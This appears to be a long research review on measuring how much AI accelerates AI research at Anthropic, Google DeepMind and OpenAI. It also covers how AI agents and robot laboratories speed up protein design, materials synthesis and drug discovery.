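Forethought summarises the overall range as 2 to 20 times. Most of the five researchers thought the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint, and one said experiments already had to wait for compute. They disagreed much more about how far better thinking could get around this. Researcher 5 thought better experiment design would speed up the experimental part of a project by 10 to 15 per cent, while researcher 4 expected a factor of 2 to 5. Part of the uncertainty was about small experiments, because AI could write and run many more of them, but some techniques work only in large models.

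The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow or shrink. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold gain at first and about threefold over a longer period, perhaps because the easy improvements would run out. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the gain to increase. A software intelligence explosion needs the gains to keep growing, so this disagreement matters as much as the size of the initial gain.

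Five opinions can show which mechanisms experienced researchers take seriously, but they cannot give a reliable average. The interviewers found the five through their own professional networks and think the group best represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews also took place before agents could do the engineering in the tests above. In the CES formula with equal weights, a twofold gain from 900 times the labour implies a ρ of about −1, which limits the pace of progress to 2 times its starting level. A 20-fold gain implies a ρ of about −0.07 and a limit of around 20,000 times, so the interviews hardly narrow the dispute. However, all five expected a gain far smaller than the increase in labour.

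One of them also raised the problem of moving from AI research to other fields. Robotics, protein folding and fusion reactor control all need data from the physical world, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with how fast AI could think. This researcher suggested using the extra thinking to build advanced laboratories that could provide physical feedback fast enough to keep up.

Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate over an intelligence explosion relies on weak data, and that experiments are now the best way to improve it. Trammell has proposed a test with larger and larger teams of agents, and the most useful experiments would vary compute as well. For example, teams of 1, 10 and 100 agents could each work on the same research problem with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours. If larger teams got much further with the same compute, labour would be substituting for compute.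 If they improved only when they also had more compute, then compute would be a bottleneck, at least at that scale.

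## Measured progress inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models in research every day, so if AI already speeds up AI research, their records should show it. Those records are harder to interpret than a controlled test because no company has a comparison group that works without AI, and companies keep adding chips and people while their models improve. Conflicting figures from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeared in the autumn of 2026.

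### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not test the unreleased models itself, so the scores are Anthropic's own.

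The main public measurement is how fast scores rise on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR could include unreleased models because it knew when most employees had got access to them. These models affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7.

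The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a marker can grade the answer.

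This judgement also depends on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. For readers asking whether compute limits AI research, this is the most interesting finding in the assessment, but it is also among the hardest to check.

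METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where they depended on redacted material. It also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Anthropic had its own interests because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

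There is little sign, however, that the company pushed the number up. In the public version of its August report, it said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called that estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

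### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. That figure is a subjective guess by people who had seen the private data, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

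Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If the overall pace doubles, crediting AI with 80 per cent of the increase would give 1.8. Their lower number fits a calculation that multiplies the effects of different causes, as is usually necessary for growth rates. AI then contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and other causes contribute 2^0.2, or 1.15.

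The multiplier of 1.7 covers all AI progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs, while the 1.5 that *AI 2027* gave for early 2026 covered only algorithms. If algorithms account for half of progress and compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve 2.4 times as fast to produce an overall pace of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues put this five months ahead of the scenario.

METR's comparison may miss one kind of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training runs, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

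software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. Taking 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent gives AI labour a share of 44 per cent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

The effect of that share on the AI-driven pace is large:

| Overall pace, compared with the past | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 80% | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 50% |
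|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Tadepalli reasons from Anthropic's incentives, not from a record of how many research chips it had. One could also fairly reply that AI caused the whole gain at Anthropic if AI was the reason for buying the chips. But a gain that needed more research compute is not evidence for a software intelligence explosion, which has to run on existing hardware.

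Another possible explanation is that Anthropic changed how it trains its models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the slope of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and then stayed constant. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's slope changed in the same way in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, because agents were not good enough at the time, so Anthropic may just have made the same change in training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

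This explanation is compatible with METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress remained fast a year later. A new training method could have caused a single, permanent increase in the slope. If AI is the cause and its help keeps growing, the slope should steepen further, so another year of scores would help distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow for a time before October 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

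### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. DeepMind relied only on its own judgement to separate AI's contribution from other causes, as Anthropic did in its August report.

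DeepMind also found that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure measures how independently AI works and is a poor guide to how much it speeds up coding. If AI did the other 12 per cent instantly and saved no time on the 88 per cent, coding would be only 1.14 times as fast. But the 88 per cent also includes any change that used to take an engineer a day and now takes ten minutes of steering, which is a much larger speedup.

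The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that, in an interview published on 29 November, the senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (here, AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. The company's position may have changed within two months, but the two statements can also both be true. Because improvements get harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed by 30 per cent. A multiplier of 1.4 from AI would then have kept the index almost exactly on its old line, so AI would be a major factor in the gains without any visible acceleration.

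By the same reasoning, METR's figure for Anthropic could be too low, because it compares the company's current progress with its past progress, not with what it would now achieve without AI. But Kavukcuoglu gave no number, and an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, even one the company measured itself.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI released a different kind of record in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of models going back to GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

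loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of zero. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

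Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 of these models for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend broke in February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

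The curve does not separate AI's contribution from that of compute or staff, because loss reflects the combined effect of a larger run, better data and better algorithms, whether people or AI found them. A commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks most of the break has an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that no large run had used. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the whole backlog and then use chips it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession.

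gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as established, and the timing fits well. It also implies that the fast decline should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare chips. An AI-driven decline would continue. A heavier share of code in the training data could also have lowered this loss in particular, since the test text is code.

Other measures of capability, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, don't show the break. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a note that had less review than METR's usual research. If it is right, one model could be much better than another at predicting text and still gain less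 from long reasoning. OpenAI's sevenfold figure and Anthropic's twofold one therefore can't be compared as if they measured the same kind of progress.

### Kaplan on two uses of compute

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

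Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. This fits METR's finding that larger training runs did not cause the acceleration.

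Yet Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are about different uses of chips. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a final training run, but finding those algorithms uses a lot of research compute. Forecasters who expect fast progress can point out that intelligence has become its main source, while sceptics can answer that intelligence contributed so much because researchers had so many chips to test ideas on.

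Smaller final runs also affect the dispute over near-frontier experiments. If a frontier model takes less compute than outsiders assumed, a company can run more experiments close to that size. Davidson argued that such experiments cannot be the bottleneck, because algorithmic progress stayed fast as they became scarcer. At Anthropic they may not have become scarcer, and having more of them could even have contributed to the acceleration there. Only a record of the company's experiments could settle this.

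### Why staff report larger gains

Employees who use AI give much higher figures than any of these trends. The surveys ask different questions:

| Survey | What people estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026, 130 staff in research teams | Output with the model Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | Median of 4 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Speed-up in coding | Geometric mean of 4 times |
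| METR, published in May 2026 | Change in speed of work | Median of 3 times |
| METR, same survey | Change in value of work | Medians from 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic, October 2026, informal polls on Slack | Speed at their own work with the best internal model | Average of about 12 times |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the March figure, and the August update by Lifland and colleagues reports the April one. The two figures may describe the same poll, so their agreement should not count as confirmation. Both are far above the 1.04 to 1.2 that METR measured in its developer experiment.

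Part of the gap is the difference between speed and value. METR (2026) asked about both and expected speed to come out higher. When a task takes less effort, people do more of it, including work that was not worth doing before. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in April 2026. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it. Counting those years as time saved gives a very large speed-up for a useful but modest improvement.

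Anthropic's count of code has the same problem. Its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The real gain may still be substantial. Thomas Kwa argues in a July entry in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that individual researchers work more than twice as fast.

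METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. People who no longer work without AI also have less and less to compare their current speed with.

Measured times can understate the speedup from AI, and METR thinks its own did because heavy users of AI stayed out of the experiment. Staff at an AI company also know their models' strengths, use the models before release and can adapt them to their own work. Their speedup is probably well above 1.2 but below what they report.

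In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that a fourfold speed-up, taken literally, means that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He considers this very unlikely. According to the August update by Lifland and colleagues, he privately estimated the gain for AI research labour at a factor of 1.7.

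METR's estimate for Anthropic makes the higher figures harder to dismiss. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the increase in labour needed to produce it. Larger training runs supply part of progress, so algorithms would have to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and research compute matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, labour has to increase by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times. After allowing for the easy improvements the company has already used up, Cotra arrives at about 10, close to the 12 in the Slack polls.

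In this model, with equal weights, labour that is 1.7 times as productive speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.3 and overall progress by about 1.15. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 is therefore inconsistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, unless the gain in labour grew severalfold between the summer and October. Either people inside Anthropic had become far faster than most outsiders believed, or AI contributed much less to the acceleration than METR guessed. The polls are too informal to show which is true, and METR itself treated them as very loose evidence.

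If METR's estimate and Cotra's range are right, they also constrain ρ, the number that sets how easily labour can replace compute. With equal weights on labour and compute, and research compute growing only as fast as before, ρ = −1 would cap the speed-up in algorithms at 2, so most of the range of 2 to 3 would be impossible. A threefold speed-up would need 42 times the labour at ρ = −0.5, compared with 12 times at −0.2 and 9 times at zero. This is the nearest thing to a field measurement of ρ, whose value is disputed, and it supports forecasters who expect fast acceleration. But the calculation fails if research compute grew faster than before, as Tadepalli argues.

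Changes in survey answers over time may be more reliable than any single answer. In the Anthropic surveys that Lifland and colleagues use, the reported coding speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. They lengthen the doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was an unusually strong model. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, the doubling time is unaffected, but it would be too short if their exaggeration has grown as they became less used to working without AI.

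### Which indicators could settle the dispute

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on these questions with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off. Each camp could explain away most evidence. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, the first camp expects the rest to follow sooner, while the second replies that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. METR's twofold estimate, which applies to well-specified tasks, fits both accounts.

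Toner and colleagues still think companies should report more, and some of the indicators they list would distinguish between the explanations better than others. One of the more useful indicators is the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss. If a company can reach the same loss with a third of the compute, its methods have become three times as efficient, whatever the size of its latest run. If OpenAI had published the training compute for each loss, outsiders could have estimated how much of the break came from larger runs. Anthropic redacted some of its evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Even this indicator would not show whether people or AI found the better methods, or how many experiments it took to find them.

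To show how much AI is taking over research decisions, a company would have to report how it divides its research compute between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI. A growing share for AI would show that managers trust its judgement with a scarce resource, which is better evidence than the amount of code it writes. New kinds of work for human researchers would be evidence that AI is not replacing them. If progress keeps requiring work that AI cannot yet do, AI research could speed up a great deal and still depend on people.

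Anthropic has published some early evidence on its models' research judgement. It asked Claude models what they would do next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. The best model beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but the rise is some evidence that the models' judgement is improving.

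In another project, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Sceptics who see near-frontier compute as the bottleneck expect this, because methods that work in small experiments can fail in large ones.

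Workshop participants also disagreed about what automated AI research would do for other sciences. Some thought it obvious that an AI capable of improving AI would soon be good at most things. Others expected it to need costly data from each new field, so a company might fully automate its own research and still lack the data it needed in other fields. According to Toner and colleagues, the outcome depends on how much data an AI needs to learn a new task and how much a field relies on experiments that must be done in sequence. They suggest measuring whether AI learns from less data as AI research becomes more automated, how useful training in simulation is in the real world, and how well automated data collection works. The figures from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI don't measure any of these.

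## Laboratory demonstrations in biology, chemistry and materials

AI was slower to succeed in biology than in mathematics or physics, and Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributed this to the field's dependence on laboratory work. A year later, general-purpose models design proteins that bind to their targets and write furnace recipes that work on the first attempt. People or robots still do the physical work, and most of the published time savings come from the steps before it.

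### Furnace recipes that worked first time

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes how a Google team used Co-Scientist, a group of cooperating AI agents based on Gemini models, with a semi-automated furnace. The furnace does chemical vapour deposition, in which heated ingredients vaporise, react and settle on a surface as a thin film. A recipe sets the temperatures, gas flows, quantities and timing. Because furnaces differ in size and in how gas moves through them, a recipe from one laboratory often fails in another, and researchers usually need several trial runs to adapt it.

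The team wanted to grow single-layer films of three semiconductors: molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons at length, adapted the recipes to the laboratory's constraints within minutes. This work usually takes days, according to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder. All three films grew at the first attempt, though a person still had to load the samples. The crystals were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised recipes, and Schmidgall said it was unknown whether the adapted recipes would work in other laboratories.

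Writing a recipe in minutes saves thinking time, but getting it right the first time also saves furnace runs, which matters more if experiments are the bottleneck. Each run still takes as long as before, typically some hours with heating and cooling, but someone who would have needed five runs now needs one. It is unclear how many runs the AI saved, because no human team worked on the same three films in the same furnace for comparison. Three successes are also a small sample, since a method that works half the time would succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight. All three materials are also well known, so the model had many published recipes to draw on.

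The team spent much longer on a less familiar problem, trying to find a safer way to make an MXene, a layered titanium carbide that chemists normally produce by etching with hazardous chemicals. After 25 rounds of human feedback on Co-Scientist's recipes, the furnace produced a layered material that resembles the target, but its atomic structure still needs to be confirmed. The contrast suggests that AI saves the most experiments where researchers have already done many.

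In a third project, Co-Scientist used a small number of images to predict the patterns that colonies of engineered bacteria form at different concentrations of a chemical. Three of the four shape features it predicted matched unpublished laboratory measurements. With predictions like this, researchers can grow colonies at a few concentrations and calculate the patterns at the others. However, the predictions worked only between conditions already measured, and the researchers acknowledge that the method does not extend to new systems.

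### A hypothesis in two days, after most of a decade

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) explains how the system of the same name produces hypotheses, its original purpose. Some agents propose ideas from the scientific literature and others criticise them. A ranking agent then runs a tournament of simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses and scores them with Elo ratings, as in chess. Another agent combines and refines the leading ideas. Most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases. These checks can show that an idea contradicts known results, but they cannot establish that a new idea is true.

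The best-known result concerns how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working this out, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). In 2024, before the team had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it produced five ranked explanations. The first was the team's own, that the bacteria's mobile genetic elements take tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

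Google Cloud (2026) compares the two days with ten years in its marketing slides. That would be a speed-up of more than 1,800 times, but the team's ten years include the experiments that proved the hypothesis, and Co-Scientist's two days include no experiments. Penadés could recognise the first explanation as correct only because his laboratory had already tested it. A team with the same list and no results would have had to test the first explanation, and then the second if the first failed.

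Suppose the team spent six of the ten years on wrong ideas and four proving the right one. Starting with the right hypothesis would then have cut the project to four years, a 2.5-fold speed-up. That is a large gain, and DeepMind reasonably says the insight would have saved the team years. But Co-Scientist's two-day answer may have depended on some of the team's early work. A 2023 paper from the team had already reported that these genetic elements take tails from viruses, so part of the answer was in print before Co-Scientist was given the problem.

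A search for liver drugs was a better test, because nobody knew the answer beforehand. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing medicines that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two candidates from his own reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate.

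Five drugs are too few to show that the AI chooses better than the expert. If two of the five worked and the AI chose no better than the expert, both would still be among the AI's three picks 30 per cent of the time. The result does show that AI can find useful candidates in a literature too large for one person to read.

In another Co-Scientist project, on acute myeloid leukaemia, experts chose five drugs for laboratory tests from the AI's 30 highest-ranked proposals, and three of the five killed leukaemia cells. The experts' selection may have contributed as much to that success rate as the AI's ranking. Choosing the drugs also took the experts' time, as does checking the AI's output for errors. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, says that one invented claim on page 10 of an output can make the whole output useless.

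### Protein designs and how many of them bind

Protein design provides larger samples. The first goal is usually a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in inflammation or cancer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports laboratory evidence of binding for five targets. GPT-6.2 reasoned about how two proteins might fit together and wrote code to work out a suitable three-dimensional shape. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected candidates, which the protein company Onava made and tested.

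Of 322 designs, 35 bound to their targets, or 10.9 per cent. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 binders for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. If the designs were spread evenly over the five targets, the success rate ranged from about 28 per cent to under 2 per cent. The average is a poor guide to the success rate for a new target.

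RFdiffusion, a model built for protein design, had a hit rate of 19 per cent in its original paper, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's hit rate was lower, but the two campaigns did not test the same set of targets side by side. In a second round, OpenAI's models redesigned the sequences of antibody parts that already bound their targets. Of 182 redesigned sequences for small antibodies called nanobodies, 128 (70 per cent) still bound, as did 179 of 272 fragments (66 per cent) from five antibodies used as medicines. These rates are much higher because preserving binding is easier than creating it.

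A contest to design binders for TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, allows a fairer comparison between AI agents and people. According to thenote.app, 12 of 35 designs from AI agents bound (34 per cent), compared with 25 of 65 from human designers (38 per cent). With so few designs, chance could easily explain the difference. A person designed the tightest binder in the contest.

Other companies and universities report similar work with less direct comparisons. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models produced 1,320 designs for 15 targets and that outside laboratories tested the designs. *Latent-Y* (2026) reports that a design agent from the company Latent Labs succeeded on 67 per cent of nine targets, counting a target as a success if at least one design worked. OpenAI's rate would be 100 per cent by that measure.

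The Latent-Y agent also made expert-led design campaigns 56 times as fast, compared with independent experts' estimates of how long the work would take without it. Such estimates are weaker evidence than timing unaided projects. The figure also covers only the design. If a project needed eight weeks of design and four weeks of laboratory testing, a 56-fold gain would cut the design to one day and the project to just over four weeks, making it 2.9 times as fast overall.

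Adaptyv Bio, which runs automated tests for protein designers, says it converts each protein sequence into a DNA sequence and assembles the DNA from its building blocks. It then makes the protein in a cell-free system, a liquid containing the machinery that cells use to build proteins, and tests it, for example for binding. This laboratory work often takes a few weeks in the industry, but a laboratory can process hundreds of designs together.

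Teams test designs together, so a better hit rate mostly saves money. At OpenAI's average hit rate of 10.9 per cent, a team needs 26 designs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one binder, and at 50 per cent it needs 5. Either number fits on one standard 96-well plate, so the wait is the same. But a low hit rate can cause delays. If only one design in 64 binds, as OpenAI's result for TrkA would suggest if its designs were split evenly, a plate of 96 designs contains no binder about 22 per cent of the time, and the team has to wait for another batch.

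OpenAI's result also suggests that progress in general AI carries over to at least one area of laboratory science, protein design. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, designed new binders with some help from specialised models. On a computer test of ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, it scored 0.57, against 0.41 for the earlier GPT-5.6. On another benchmark, for design, an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements in 43.7 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. OpenAI warns that memorised data may have affected some of the benchmarks.

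The laboratory results are harder to predict from such scores. In earlier work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI wrote that computer tests of protein models often have limited value, because a higher score may not mean a more useful protein. OpenAI has not yet shown that the 35 binders are specific to their targets, stable, biologically active or safe, all of which a medicine has to be.

AI's plans also need review by people who know what a particular laboratory can do. In the Virtual Lab project at Stanford and Biohub, AI agents took a few days to build a computer pipeline and design dozens of small antibodies against new variants of the coronavirus. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job* reports that two of the antibodies showed particular promise when John Pak's laboratory tested them. Pak explains in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop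 AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* that the agents did not know what equipment the laboratory had, so its scientists had to decide which suggestions were worth pursuing. The agents also tended to agree with each other too readily.

### A-Lab and the dispute over its materials

All of these projects left much of the physical work to people or to an outside testing company. A self-driving laboratory is meant to automate that work too, with software choosing the next experiment and robots carrying it out. The best-known example is A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory operate together. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, its researchers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 inorganic compounds it attempted over 17 days.

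The list of compounds came from computer predictions. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The robots then X-rayed each product, and other software compared the resulting pattern with the one expected for the target compound. If the product was wrong, the system tried a different recipe.

Outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. The dispute was largely about how to read the X-ray patterns. Two compounds can have nearly identical patterns if they contain the same elements in almost the same arrangement. In the predicted crystals, each metal had its own fixed positions, but the critics thought the metals were probably mixed at random over the same positions in about two-thirds of the claimed successes. Chemists already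 knew many of those mixed compounds. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that *Nature* later corrected the paper.

Nobody disputed that robots could mix and bake powders around the clock. The 41 successes in 17 days amount to more than two products a day, but according to the critics, none was a new material. The weak step was validation, which A-Lab had left to software. An expert checking every pattern would have caught more mistakes, but would have added to the 17 days.

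Three years on, A-Lab is much faster. Its AI agent interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments, while people set the direction and improve the machines. Sisson puts its pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. Baking the powders is not 100 times faster, so most of the gain has to come from running many samples at once, working at night and reducing idle time between steps.

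### Robot laboratories in 2026

The largest runs now involve thousands of tests. In 2025, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, which designs and installs such laboratories. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making protein without living cells, robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. OpenAI and Ginkgo reported testing more than 36,000 different mixtures over six rounds and cutting the cost of production to about 40 per cent below the previous best. Scientific American described the work as having "unprecedented speed". No human team could test about 6,000 mixtures per round by hand. The model still had to wait for results six times. The project also optimised a known process for a test protein, for which the robots could measure success directly.

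Materials scientists have similar systems. CRESt, which MIT introduced in September 2025, uses published research, chemical compositions, microscope images and researchers' advice to choose recipes, and robots test the resulting materials. In one project, it searched through more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months to find a better fuel cell catalyst.

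Faults are still common enough to need people on call. At A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty ingredient container stops the work. The robots cannot always reset themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert during the night, checks the laboratory's cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem. When the laboratory was new, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so a robot could start it.

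*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists problems in automated biology that are harder to notice than a stopped machine, including silent failures, conditions that drift over time, contamination, mixed-up samples and unclear instructions. If a robot fails to add a reagent and nobody notices, the AI treats the result as real and plans the next round around it. Even rare faults add up. If each step in a 50-step procedure works 99 per cent of the time, the whole procedure runs without a fault only 61 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure rises to 95 per cent.

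Mistakes are also harder to undo in a laboratory than on a computer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioProAgent* that a wrong instruction to a robot can damage equipment or ruin the experiment. Their system combines a language model with a fixed set of permitted states and transitions to keep its plans within what the laboratory can safely do.

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, published in October 2026, describes agents that design molecules, test them in Google's own robot laboratory and use the results to improve the next design. Some of the proteins they found bind cancer targets tightly, at single-digit nanomolar concentrations. The software keeps a digital copy of the workbench and checks for problems such as collisions, empty containers and the wrong type of plate before it sends a command, according to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*.

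Those checks cannot establish whether a promising result is real. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system identified a molecule as an improvement, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise the target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. The control required an extra test but probably saved several rounds of work on a false lead. Researchers still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots, and Google calls the system a research prototype.

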